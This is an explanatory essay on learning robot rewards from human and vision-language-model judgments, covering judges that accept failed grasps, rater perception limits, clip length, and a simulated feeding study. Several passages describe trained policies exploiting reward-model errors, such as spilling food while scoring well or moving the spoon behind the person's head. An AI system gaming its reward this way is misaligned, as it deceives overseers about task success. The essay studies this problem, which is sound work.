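A judge can also have the decisive view and ignore it. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) shows a robot that tried to put grapes in a box but never closed its gripper. From one camera the grapes seem to be between the gripper's jaws, but from two others they are plainly still on the table. The model judging the attempt received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded. This is close to the 2017 case, except that here the judge had the information that was missing then. Adding a camera near the fingers doesn't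 reliably improve training either. In *MVR* (2026), a method that derives rewards from video, the average success rate over ten tasks was 0.51 with a wrist camera and 0.54 without it, a difference well within the spread of the results. The wrist camera helped on some tasks where local contact decides the outcome, such as unplugging a peg, but led to slightly worse results on some that need only broad arm movements.

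Contact readings can help show whether a robot hand is touching an object, which is what cameras show least well, but there is little evidence on how much they help a judge. Four of the fourteen data sources that Navasardyan and colleagues used contain force readings or sound, yet their tests used only images and the instruction. *RoboTacDex* (2026) reports that touch sensing did not raise the success rate of humanoid robot policies, though it changed how they failed, from spinning idly to getting stuck or making adjustments. Those policies were carrying out a task rather than judging one, and a judge might make better use of the same signal. Contact information is readily available in a simulator, and Luo and colleagues used it, together with joint positions, to label every attempt. With such data, an engineer can calculate whether the fingers touch the object and needs no rater for that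 part of the task.

Lifting works with a single camera. If the hand in the earlier example rises by 10 cm, the region it hides at the object's distance moves up by 15 cm, so an object it has not grasped stays where it was and comes into view. Navasardyan and colleagues examined errors by hand and concluded that automated judges do well when an object's visible motion shows the outcome and poorly when the outcome depends on physical contact. This indirectly supports lifting, which should make the judge's task easier by letting it infer contact from motion, although they did not test this.

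A lift still shows only that the robot is holding the object. *RoboReward* (2026) includes an attempt in which the robot ended up holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics, gave the attempt five out of five. Shaking the object would expose a weak grip but could also spill or damage it.

### How often automated judges accept a failure

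Vision-language models now do much of the judging that people did in 2017, because a single experiment can produce thousands of attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 of these models on 2,197 attempts. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures it recognizes. Guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, but no model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on precise contact.

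When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". One of them, Gemma-4-31B-it, often identified the doubtful point in its written reasoning but passed the attempt anyway, as if only failure needed proof. Thinking for longer did not help, since its wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 judgments but making 160 correct ones wrong.

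For training, the share of failures that a judge accepts matters most. The model that Pacaud and colleagues trained recognized 91% of successful actions and 76% of failed ones, so it accepted 24% of failures. It did better on failed grasps, accepting 14% of attempts in which the gripper never closed and 11% of those in which the gripper closed but missed or pushed imprecisely.

Even at these rates, accepted failures can outnumber real successes early in training. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed and the judge's overall rates stay the same. It would accept about 46 of the successes and 228 of the 950 failures, so 83% of the attempts it rewarded would be failures. If the accepted failures share a recognizable look, the policy can learn to produce it.

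Newer judges are much better on robots they were trained on. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge that takes ten frames from the main camera and the final frame from any others. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on a type of robot arm that also appeared in its training data. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 93.3% on the same attempts with only four frames. On attempts from laboratories and robots outside its specialized training, Chen's judge scored 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% scored by the model it was built on.

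These accuracy scores exclude the hardest videos. Chen had one person label 200 clips that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared publicly, and left out the 65 that were too ambiguous to call a success or a failure. A better model might classify some of them, but where the decisive contact is out of view, only another camera or sensor can resolve the ambiguity.

When the evidence is visible, the models' mistakes mostly begin with misperceiving the images. Pacaud and colleagues had a person examine the written reasoning for 300 judgments. In 68% to 93% of the wrong ones, depending on the data set, the model had misdescribed the images before it began to reason about them. The pattern extends beyond robots. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models came from misperceiving things such as scale, shape or the direction an object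 faces, while only 5% came from errors in abstract reasoning.

Reinforcement learning then favors behavior that exploits such mistakes. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, with a vision-language model as the only source of reward. The robots succeeded at least half the time on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on five with Gemini 3 Pro. In most of the failures, the judge reported high progress while the true score stayed low. The judges missed brief events, misread objects that were partly out of view, and gave credit for closeness or alignment when the task was not complete. A hand in front of an object could be rewarded because of either of the last two errors.

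Schroeder and colleagues trained their own judge, and robots trained with it reached the same success rate on 24 of the 40 tasks. Its failures came more often from rewards too flat or noisy to learn from than from high scores for failed behavior. Part of the improvement came from its training videos, which included clumsy and failed attempts as well as expert ones. When the team retrained it on only expert videos and simple reversals of them, it gave inflated scores to scenes that just looked close to the goal, and robots exploited this more often.

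## What people can judge from short clips and still views

People also tend to approve robot grasps that fail. In *Visual cues used to evaluate grasps from images*, Sundberg, Litwinczyk and colleagues (2016) showed participants front and side views of a robot hand grasping an object and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how successful the grasp would be. The researchers knew which grasps worked. Most of the wrong predictions were false positives, where participants expected a grasp to succeed and it failed. The problem was worse for grasps ranked as human-like.

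The two views were at right angles, so each showed the depth that the other hid. A side view would have shown that the 2017 robot hand had stopped in front of its object. These participants had both views and still erred mostly by judging grasps too favorably, so hidden depth was probably not their main problem. Whether a grasp holds also depends on how hard the fingers press and how slippery the surface is, which people can't see in a picture.

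An unbiased rater will still make more false positives than false negatives if most of the grasps are bad, so a majority of false positives does not by itself prove a bias. Suppose 70 of 100 grasps fail and a rater misjudges one in five of both the good and the bad grasps. The rater wrongly approves 14 bad grasps and wrongly rejects 6 good ones, so 70% of the errors are false positives even though the error rate is the same for both kinds. The result for human-like grasps is better evidence of a bias, unless those grasps also failed more often than the rest.

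The eye-tracking data suggest where the errors came from. Earlier research had identified several places people look when grasping things with their own hands. The participants looked at two of these, the object's center line and its top, but they looked at the robot's fingers, wrist and arm instead of the contact points, where the fingers meet the object. They used one picture mostly to work out the object's position and shape, and the other to check where the fingers and wrist were. A rater who mainly checks the hand's pose could easily approve a familiar-looking grasp with poor contact. Gaze data can't confirm this explanation, however, because people also notice things they aren't looking at directly.

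Allani (2016), in *Analyzing Human Gaze Patterns During Grasping Tasks To Advance Robotic Grasping*, had people grasp objects with their own hand and with a robotic one. They looked at the objects in much the same way with either hand, but spent far more time looking at the robotic hand than at their own, particularly at its wrist and fingers. In a follow-up study, people judged grasps from images more accurately when the camera angle clearly showed the features they wanted to see. An engineer choosing a camera position for raters can therefore start by finding out which features the raters look for.

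### Picture ratings against a robot's own tests

In *Using Crowdsourcing to Generate Surrogate Training Data for Robotic Grasp Prediction*, Unrath, Zhang and colleagues (2014) had already tried training on such judgments to avoid the slow work of testing every grasp on a physical robot. According to Popular Science, the team paid internet users to look at photos of 522 grasps on nine everyday objects and rate how secure each grasp looked from 1 to 5. A three-fingered robot hand then tried the same grasps, picking up each object and shaking it. The team trained one predictor of grasp quality on the crowd's ratings and another on the robot's results.

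The predictor trained on the robot's tests had an area under the ROC curve of 0.766, and the one trained on the crowd's ratings had 0.659. A score of 0.659 means that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful grasp above a randomly chosen failed one about 66% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Predictors trained on the crowd's ratings improved on guessing, which scores 0.5, by only about 60% as much as those trained on the robot's tests, although Popular Science describes the difference as small. Unrath and colleagues report that the crowd-trained predictors were almost as accurate in certain regions of the feature space, meaning for certain kinds of grasp. For those grasps, a picture apparently contains most of the relevant information.

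These scores measure how well the trained predictors did, so they are more like a test of a reward model than a test of the raters' eyesight. They also don't show whether the raters were too generous overall, because adding a point to every grasp would change neither the ranking nor the score. Uniform generosity would do no harm in RLHF either, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward. Generosity is harmful when raters favor some grasps over others, as Sundberg and colleagues found with human-like grasps.

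Another experiment tested people's judgment of a grasp's shape separately from their judgment of whether it would hold. John, Carter and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Planned Robotic Grasp Ranges*, had 13 people move a robot arm into position around household objects and set its fingers with sliders. For each grasp, participants also showed how far the hand could shift along the object and still succeed. Software then computed grasps between the original and the one at the end of the range, and online participants judged from pictures which of those two each in-between grasp resembled more. For over half of the in-between grasps, every answer was correct.

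The robot then picked up and shook the objects. The grip held in 434 of 455 trials, including 75 of the 80 with in-between grasps. The five failures with in-between grasps all occurred in the 10 such trials with a wine glass. So the participants' intuition that a hand can slide between two good positions was mostly right, but it did not help them foresee the problem with the glass. John and colleagues also asked online participants whether the pictured grasps would work. Nearly all of the grasps did work, so the answers are weak evidence of how well people spot a failure.

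Limited image resolution can make failures very hard to see. John and colleagues note that a positioning error of a millimeter or two is enough to make a grasp fail. In an image 960 pixels wide that shows a meter of the scene, two millimeters is about two pixels.

People can also be too pessimistic. In another part of the study, participants had to teach the robot how not to pick things up and show that each bad grasp failed. Some accidentally found good grasps, even though they had positioned the hand themselves.

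### What a few seconds of movement add

A still picture doesn't show the lift. Maiello, Schepko and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Can Visually Judge Grasp Quality and Refine Their Judgments*, measured how much seeing the lift helps people judge a grasp, using human hands instead of robotic ones. Each object consisted of ten small cubes of wood or brass, and the researchers marked two ways of gripping it between thumb and forefinger. According to a mathematical model, one grip was near-optimal and the other was worse. The worse grip might twist the hand into an awkward angle, need a wide opening between the fingers, hide more of the object from view, or hold the object far from its center of mass so that it tended to rotate.

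Participants said which grip was better. They did this after looking at the object and imagining both grips, after watching videos of another person using both, or after trying both themselves. The percentages below are 95% intervals for how often their choices matched the model's, and guessing would give 50%:

| Participants and objects | Looking only | Watching videos | Grasping |
|---|---|---|---|
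| 21 people, 16 objects | 61–72% | Not tested | 75–83% |
| 25 people, 6 harder objects | 49–62% | Not tested | 68–83% |
| 25 other people, the same 6 objects | 39–54% | 60–76% | 65–79% |

On the harder objects, people who only looked did no better than chance. With a video, people did much better than chance, and the researchers found no significant difference between watching and grasping. This is encouraging for anyone who rates clips, because the videos were limited. The people in them had three seconds to reach for the object, move it and bring their hand back. The videos were filmed through a single lens from roughly the grasping person's point of view, and viewers saw each video once.

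The size of the improvement is not typical, though, because the researchers picked the six objects for which looking had failed and grasping had succeeded in the first experiment, which left the most room for video to help. The data are also compatible with grasping being up to 16 percentage points better than watching. The researchers scored answers as correct if they agreed with the model, rather than checking them with a physical test. Maiello and colleagues think the model was probably incomplete, since an object that rotates may come to rest against the palm and become more stable.

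In the example videos, signs that a person is having difficulty include taking longer to lift the object, a slight wobble of the object, and a first approach along a path that doesn't work. Maiello and colleagues also cite experiments in which observers estimated the size and weight of unseen objects by watching someone else reach for and lift them.

A robot may not give the same signs as a person. People move differently when they lift a heavy box than when they lift a light one, and viewers know from experience what the difference means. A robot arm that follows a fixed path will lift both boxes in almost the same way, as long as its motors are strong enough. Training could weaken the clues further. If raters mark down wobbling, the policy learns to avoid visible wobbling, perhaps by moving slowly without improving its grip. These studies did not test this, because the grasps were fixed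 in advance and did not respond to the ratings.

Raters can use visible motion as a stand-in for effort, which they can't see. For Reacher, a task in which a jointed arm moves its tip to a target, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* told participants that the robot's actions were torques and that slow, controlled movements were better than fast, unstable ones. This substitution helps only when large torques produce fast motion.

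### How long a clip has to be

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. One answer about a longer clip covers more behavior, so it gives the reward model more information. But the answer is still a single choice, and the model has to infer which of the many frames it was about.

The raters' time matters as well. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer ones, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. In simplified form, the time T for one comparison of clips of length L is

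$$T = \max(T_0,\; kL)$$

where T₀ is the time it takes to get oriented and k is the time spent per second of clip. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest clips for which the time was already growing in proportion, which is the point where the two terms are equal.

Suppose T₀ is 4 seconds, which fits the reported answering times of three to five seconds, and the turning point is at 1.5 seconds of video. With 1.5-second clips, a rater then judges 900 pairs an hour. With half-second clips, the rater still judges 900 pairs, but each covers a third as much behavior. With six-second clips, each pair takes 16 seconds, so the rater judges 225 an hour. The total amount of video is the same as with 1.5-second clips, but the reward model gets a quarter as many answers.

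The team also trained robot agents on comparisons of single frames and found that matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. A program generated the labels in that test from the score, so the result shows that single frames give the reward model little information, but it doesn't measure how well people judge them. The team's statements about human raters are based on general experience, and they give no figures. They add that longer clips were often easier to compare in Atari games because they provide more context.

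In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated single clips of Hopper that were limited to 200 steps. The researchers judged clips of 50 steps too short to assess the behavior, and expected much longer clips to make reward learning harder. They give this as a reason for their design and do not report ratings at different lengths. Under Hopper's standard settings, each step simulates 0.008 seconds, so 50 steps last 0.4 seconds and 200 steps last 1.6 seconds, close to the length that Christiano and colleagues chose.

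The instructions suggest why 0.4 seconds would be too short. Participants were to give the worst rating to a robot that fell immediately, a better one to a robot that stood briefly before falling, a better one still to a robot that hopped once, and the best ratings to several hops in a row. Nobody can tell one hop from several in a clip that ends before the first landing. In Reacher, by contrast, 50 steps covered a whole episode, so participants could see whether the arm reached the target and stayed there. A clip needs to be as long as the event the rater is judging, and no fixed number of steps guarantees that.

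A clip's length can also reveal how good the behavior was. Hopper's episodes ended early when the robot failed, so shorter clips usually showed worse behavior. A participant could have rated many clips correctly from their length alone. Christiano and colleagues had hidden such endings from their agents, and it seems sensible to hide them from raters too.

### Speed, missed events and impossible motion

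Errors in perceiving speed could also affect ratings. In 1992, the vision scientists Leland Stone and Peter Thompson showed six observers striped patterns moving across a screen, and the fainter patterns seemed slower. On average, the researchers had to slow a high-contrast pattern by 35% before it seemed to move as fast as a low-contrast one. A gray robot on a gray floor might therefore look slower than a brightly colored one moving at the same speed.

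A robot looks slower, as well as smaller, when it is farther away. One that moves sideways at 0.5 meters per second two meters from the camera crosses the screen as fast as one that moves at 1 meter per second four meters away. Raters can correct for this if they know how big the robot is. They may not need to when they compare two clips from the same camera in the same lighting, because both clips are distorted equally and the faster robot still looks faster. Distance can still distort their scores when they rate one clip at a time.

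The limits of attention cause larger errors. In 1999, the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. A person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the game. Of 192 viewers, 46% did not notice, and more missed it when the counting was harder. A year earlier, Simons and Daniel Levin had shown that people can miss changes even to what they are looking at. An experimenter asked pedestrians for directions, two men carrying a door walked between them, and, hidden behind the door, a different person took the experimenter's place. Eight of the 15 pedestrians carried on without noticing.

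Rating clips is somewhat like counting passes, in that someone following one feature, such as whether Hopper's center moves to the right, may not notice an odd movement of the foot. The 2017 screen also placed two clips side by side, and nobody can look directly at both at once. Missed events may account for some of the mistaken Atari labels that Ibarz and colleagues found, but their estimate doesn't show how many.

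People do much better when they are looking for something wrong and it happens in plain view. IntPhys 2, a 2025 collection of videos of computer-made scenes, includes events that break basic physical rules, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, changing shape, or passing through something solid. People told the possible events from the impossible ones with nearly perfect accuracy. This ability should help raters catch a simulated robot that exploits an error in the physics software, for example by pushing its foot through the floor. It won't help with a violation that looks normal, such as a motor applying more force than any real motor could, which may still produce an ordinary step.

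The following table sorts these abilities and adds what another look at the same clip could contribute. The last column is inference from the experiments, none of which tested it:

| What the rater judges | How well | Would replaying the clip help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and position in clear view | Well | Slightly, for fast movements |
| Impossible motion in clear view | Well, when people look for it | Slightly |
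| Which of two human grips is better | Fairly well once the lift is visible | Probably, since viewers could check for wobbling |
| Whether a motionless robot grasp will hold | With errors that are mostly too favorable | No, because the picture stays the same |
| Speed | With a bias that depends on contrast | No, because the bias recurs |
| Events unrelated to the task | Often missed | Yes, if the rater watches for something else |
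| Torque, friction and grip force | Not visible, and only sometimes inferable from motion | No |
| Anything outside the picture or behind an object | Not visible | Only if another part of the recording shows it |

### Trained raters who can replay

Most of these laboratory participants differed from professional raters. They were often new to the task, and some saw each video only once. Contractors in the 2017 project compared several hundred to several thousand pairs for a single task, so they had plenty of time to learn how a robot usually moves. A rater who has seen a Hopper wobble many times will probably recognize the wobble faster than a newcomer.

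Practice helps most when people find out whether they were right. Maiello and colleagues gave their participants no such feedback and found no evidence that they improved within a session. Raters in preference learning usually get no feedback either, because their judgments stand in for a correct answer that nobody has. With practice, they may become faster and more consistent but still approve the same bad grasps.

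Replaying clips also takes time. Watching a pair of 1.5-second clips again, side by side, would add 1.5 seconds to an answer that took three to five seconds. Over 5,500 Atari comparisons, that would add about 2.3 hours to a job of roughly five hours. Paying raters per comparison would discourage them from replaying clips.

The participants who rated clips of Hopper and Reacher in 2026 could replay each clip as often as they liked, and the researchers encouraged them to skip any they were unsure about. They still differed widely, using between 4 and 12 rating categories, but agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. Success in these two tasks is mostly visible in the motion, so this result may not carry over to grasping.

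In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) used longer recordings and a different point of view. Its agents acted in the Playroom, a simulated set of rooms with toys and furniture, where one player typed an instruction or question and another responded. People evaluated the agents by interacting with them directly or by watching recorded episodes, in which they could move back and forth through the agent's observations. Being able to go back matters more in the Playroom than for a clip of Hopper, because human players took an average of 28 seconds to carry out a request, and a rater may only understand near the end which earlier moment was important.

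The point of view affects the mismatch between rater and agent. A rater who watches from the agent's viewpoint gets nearly the same picture as the policy, which in the Playroom was a 96-by-72-pixel color image. In that image, the software also drew a box around any object close enough to grasp. The box helped raters judge reach, which is hard to judge from a flat picture, much as the white lines did for the robot hand.

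Rewinding can give the rater better access to earlier events than the agent had. The agent had to rely on its network's memory, while the rater could go back and look. But the rater still sees only what the agent saw. The rooms were L-shaped, and shelves and furniture blocked the view. If an agent knocked over an object behind it, rewinding would not show the fall. A person who interacts with the agent directly can walk around the corner and check.

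In one episode between two human players, the player giving instructions was looking at a red toy airplane and asked the other to lift the object next to the magenta table. The other player went to the table and lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to it. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* counts the episode as a success because the instruction fitted both objects. A rater with only the second player's view would see a clear request and a correct response, and could replay the episode many times without learning that the first player had probably meant the airplane.

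## The feeding robot: when the reward model sees less than the rater

Anyone watching a robot feed a person can see whether the food reaches the mouth, but the robot's sensors may not detect the food at all. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated feeding task to measure what happens when the labels are correct but the reward model lacks the information the raters used. A revised version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023.

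### Food that the robot cannot sense

The task comes from *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram et al., 2019), a simulator for robots that assist people with disabilities. A robot arm holds a spoon carrying small spheres that stand for food. The robot must bring the spheres to a person's mouth without spilling any, and the person's head starts at a random angle.

The simulator tracks the position of every sphere and uses these positions to compute the score. The robot gains points for bringing the spoon close to the mouth and getting food into the mouth. It loses points for large movements, for food on the floor, and for discomfort, such as food landing on the person or entering the mouth too fast. The robot receives no information about the food, because Erickson and colleagues limited its observations to what a real robot could measure. Its observations consist of 25 numbers describing the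 arm's joint angles, the positions of the spoon and the head, and the force of the spoon on the person.

The reward model normally received the same 25 numbers plus the seven joint movements that make up an action. For comparison, Tien and colleagues also gave it everything the score depends on, which added eight numbers. Four describe the food: how much is in the mouth, on the floor and on the person, and how fast it enters the mouth. Three give the spoon's previous position, and one gives the robot's total force on the person.

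All the labels were synthetic. The researchers took a policy that already fed people well and made it act at random for anywhere from none to all of its steps, so the recordings ranged from expert feeding to random movement. The largest set contained all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 recordings. A program always chose the recording with the higher true score, so the "rater" had perfect knowledge of the food and made no mistakes.

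### Three ways to train the robot

| Reward used to train the policy | Information about food and the other hidden features | Successful feeding |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | Available | 97.3% |
| Learned from preferences | Hidden | 4.0% |
| The simulator's true score | Hidden from the policy | 99.0% |

In the third row, a policy that never received the food counts succeeded 99% of the time, so a robot can feed someone without sensing the food. The first two rows alone couldn't rule out that the task was impossible without that information, whatever the reward. The remaining explanation is that the problem is the reward the robot learned from.

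That policy still benefited from the counts indirectly, because the simulator lowered the score whenever food fell, and training made the movements before the fall less common. The policy's input included the spoon's orientation, so it could learn to keep the spoon level without information about what was on it. After training, it no longer needed a score. The reward model did not have this indirect benefit. It had to infer from the preferences why some recordings were better, and the main reason was missing from its input.

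Tien and colleagues add that a reward defined only on the visible features could have produced good feeding. In principle, it could reward the robot for making the same movement in each situation as the successful policy in the third row, which can be checked from observations and actions alone. An adequate reward could therefore be written down without the missing information, but an ordinary reward model needed that information to learn one from these comparisons.

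Preference learning can be unreliable even when the reward model receives everything relevant. In the paper's main comparison, the robot trained under this condition succeeded 60.3% of the time with the largest set of labels and 5.7% with the smallest. The higher success rate in the first row, 97.3%, apparently came from a larger network. The reward model in the main comparison chose correctly on 97.6% of new pairs from the same kind of recordings, but it predicted more than twice as much reward for the policy that succeeded 60.3% of the time as for one trained on the true score. One reason was that it kept rewarding movement in the same direction after the spoon had passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head.

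Extra inputs can do harm. In the first version of the work, a linear reward model that received only the features behind the true score led to 99.7% success. Adding the robot's ordinary observations to those features made the learned rewards worse. An engineer who suspects a missing cause should therefore try adding that cause rather than every available sensor reading.

### How a joint angle earns reward

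To find out what the reward model had learned, the researchers measured how much its output changed when each input changed slightly. When the food was hidden from the model, it gave extra weight to one joint angle and two of the seven components of the action. The true score doesn't depend on that angle, and it penalizes only the overall size of an action, not its direction. The model also gave more weight to one component of the distance between spoon and mouth, which does affect the true score. The robot trained with this model brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food.

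A joint angle can predict good feeding because the successful recordings all came from similar behavior. If the expert policy usually bends the elbow a certain way while delivering food, that bend will be more common in the preferred recordings.

A simplified case with two features shows how this goes wrong. The first feature is whether the food reaches the mouth. The rater cares only about this, but the reward model doesn't receive it. The second is the bend of the elbow, which the rater ignores. The bend is 1 in the expert's posture and 0 when the arm is straight. In the recordings, food reaches the mouth in 90% of clips with a bent elbow and 10% of clips with a straight one.

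Now compare one clip of each kind. The food arrives only in the bent-elbow clip 81% of the time, and in both or neither 18% of the time. If the rater calls a tie in those cases and each clip gets half a vote, the bent elbow wins 81 + 9 = 90% of the votes. The reward model can only assign a weight w to the bend, and the Bradley–Terry formula fits those votes best when

$$w = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2$$

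A model that also received the food as an input would give the bend no weight, because the bend makes no difference to the rater once the food is known. Without that input, 2.2 is the correct weight under the training objective.

Reinforcement learning then looks for behavior with a higher predicted reward:

| Behavior | Elbow bend | Food delivered | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert feeding | 1 | Yes | 2.2 |
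| Exaggerated bend | 2 | No | 4.4 |

The recordings contained no bend of 2, so there was no data to correct the model's predictions there. It predicts that the rater would prefer the spilled food 90% of the time, but the actual rater would never prefer it.

New labels on the exaggerated bend would help only partly. A neural network could learn that a bend of 1 is good and a bend of 2 is bad. The policy could then return the elbow to 1 and still drop the food, and the network would have no input that distinguishes this from expert feeding.

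Tien and colleagues measured how far the real robot's behavior had strayed from the recordings. They trained a classifier to distinguish the situations and actions in the recordings from those the finished policy produced, then used it to calculate a divergence that would be zero if the two were distributed identically. The divergence was 4.7 when the reward model had full information and 45.7 when the food was hidden from it.

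A second measure compared the learned rewards directly with the true one, ignoring differences that would not change which policy is best. On the original recordings, the distance was 0.165 with full information and 0.684 with features hidden. It is unusual for the recordings to reveal the problem. When the team added labeling errors instead, the faulty reward was closer to the true one on the recordings than the sound reward was, and the fault appeared only in situations that the policy later reached. The effect of hiding features could therefore be detected before anyone trained a policy, but only by comparison with the true reward, which projects that rely on human preferences usually don't have.

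### Remedies that do not supply the missing cause

The team also tried two general remedies for misdirected rewards. One subtracted a penalty when the robot's behavior differed from the recordings. The penalty didn't help at any strength they tested, and the policy learned to exploit errors in the network that computed it. The other remedy, following Christiano and colleagues, alternated between training the policy and labeling its new behavior. After 50 rounds, the policy still performed badly even though the reward model continued to predict preferences well.

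A more recent approach is to ask raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can fit the preferences perfectly using color alone. The rater therefore adds a short explanation, such as that the robot picked up the large box. A language model converts the explanation into a direction in the reward model's internal representation, and training makes the preference depend on how the clips differ along that direction. Under changed conditions, such as swapped colors, these reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives.

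Size was visible in those images, however, so the explanation only had to direct training toward it. A rater of the feeding robot could write "because no food fell", but the robot's reward model would have no food in its input. Training could then link the phrase to whatever observable feature accompanied it in the recordings, perhaps the same joint angle. Hwang and colleagues designed their method to handle irrelevant features that happen to accompany the cause, and did not test it on causes that the model cannot observe.

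### Working out the hidden state from history

A robot that can't sense the food might still infer where it probably is. If the spoon has just jerked sideways, some food has probably fallen. The feeding robot's reward model could hardly use such evidence, because it scored each step separately.

This is *state aliasing*, in which different situations look the same at a given moment, as with the single frame of Pong. The event that distinguishes them may have happened more than a few frames earlier. In an example from *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an agent earns a reward for sitting on a sofa only if it has been to the toilet first.

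Zolnouri and Cayci replace the current observation with a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state based on everything the agent has observed and done. A belief's reward is the average of the possible states' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. After each step, the software predicts how the action has changed the hidden state, then raises the probability of the states that make the new observation likely and lowers the others.

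Suppose the spoon has a crude scale that reads "light" 20% of the time when the food is still there and 70% of the time when it is gone. At the start, the belief that the food is on the spoon is 90%. The robot then makes either a smooth movement or a jerky one, and the scale reads "light" both times:

| | Smooth movement | Jerky movement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the movement spills the food | 2% | 40% |
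| Belief that the food is still there, before the reading | 88% | 54% |
| Belief after the scale reads "light" | 68% | 25% |

For the jerky movement, the weights are 0.54 × 0.2 = 0.108 for food still on the spoon and 0.46 × 0.7 = 0.322 for food that is gone, so the probability that the food is still there is 25%. If food on the spoon is worth 1 and an empty spoon 0, the two histories have expected rewards of 0.68 and 0.25. A reward model that received only the scale reading would have to give them the same score.

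In practice, the software learns the probabilities in this calculation from data and gets them slightly wrong. If it put the chance of a spill from a jerky movement at 10% instead of 40%, its belief after the same reading would be 55% instead of 25%, and the reward model would receive a far too optimistic input. The next update would start from this mistaken belief and add its own error.

### When errors in the belief fade

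Updating on new observations doesn't always shrink such errors and can even enlarge them. Zolnouri and Cayci therefore assume that the environment *mixes*, which roughly means that its current state soon stops mattering. If the same action leads to largely the same possible outcomes from two different hidden states, an old mistake about which state was the real one does little harm.

Their condition uses two overlaps, each between 0 and 1. The first, κ_P, is the smallest overlap between the outcomes of the same action in any two states. The second, κ_Φ, is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. The condition is

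$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

In the paper's example with four hidden states, the overlaps are 0.71 and 0.32, so α is 0.88. The expected error in the belief is therefore at most about eight times the error the learned model adds in a single step. An overlap in outcomes of 0.75 or more satisfies the condition regardless of the observations.

Overlapping observations make the condition easier to meet because they reveal less about the state. A very informative observation changes the belief sharply, which can magnify a small error.

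Spilled food does not meet this condition, because it does not return to the spoon. In the scale example, a smooth movement leaves a full spoon full 98% of the time, and an empty spoon always stays empty, so the outcomes overlap by only 2%. The scale readings overlap by 50%. That gives α = 0.98 × 2.5 = 2.45. If the food behaved the same way, α would fall below 1 only if the readings overlapped by more than 99%, which would make the scale almost useless.

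A robot might still be able to keep track of the food. The condition is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary for good tracking, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict when events are nearly deterministic. But the guarantee does not cover spills, which are the kind of hidden fact that the feeding robot's reward model needed.

### Three sources of error in the learned reward

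Where the condition holds, the theorem limits how far the learned reward can be from the true one. In simplified form,

$$\text{reward error} \;\le\; \frac{C_1}{\sqrt{N}} + C_2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\zeta}} + C_3\sqrt{\zeta}$$

N is the number of comparisons, and ε is an upper bound on the average error in the beliefs. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on things like clip length.

The first term comes from having too few comparisons, and quadrupling their number halves it. The second comes from an inaccurate model of the environment. The third comes from regularization, a small amount ζ that the analysis adds to keep the mathematics stable when the comparisons contain little information about some feature. A larger ζ reduces the second term but increases the third. With Zolnouri and Cayci's choice of ζ, the sum of the last two terms shrinks with the square root of ε, so halving it requires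 beliefs that are four times as accurate.

More comparisons reduce only the first term. Once that term is small, a team would do better to spend money on improving the model of the environment than on more labels. However, this advice is based on an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be well below it. The limit also becomes very loose for long clips. At the settings of the paper's experiment, C₁ and C₂ both contain a factor of about 9.5 for 10-step clips, which would rise to about 22,000 for 50-step clips.

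The experiment used an artificial environment with 20 hidden states. It varied the number of comparisons from 10 to 50,000 and the error in the beliefs from 0.05 to 0.30. The error in the learned reward fell as comparisons increased and was generally larger when the beliefs were worse, as the theorem predicts. A program generated the preferences, and the researchers set the size of the belief errors instead of learning a model of the environment. They tested learning such a model and tracking hidden states separately.

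The theorem also assumes that the rater's choices depend on expected rewards under correct beliefs, as if the rater had only the agent's observations but interpreted them perfectly. This does not fit the feeding task, where the rater can see the food and so chooses differently. (Raters with mistaken beliefs raise a further problem.) Suppose one clip is equally likely to be worth 4 or 0, and the other is certainly worth 1. The first is worth 2 on average, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that it will be preferred 73% of the time. A rater who can see its actual value would prefer it 95% of the time when it is worth 4 and 27% of the time when it is worth 0, which averages to 61%. A reward model based on the 73% prediction will misinterpret those choices even if its beliefs are correct.

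Zolnouri and Cayci also leave training a policy on the learned reward to future work. They compare correct and approximate beliefs along the same recorded actions, and they limit how much the learned reward can misjudge the policy that made the recordings. But the feeding robot's reward failed most visibly on a new policy, which was behaving very differently from the recordings by the time it was spilling food in front of the person's mouth.

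## The software installer that hides its errors

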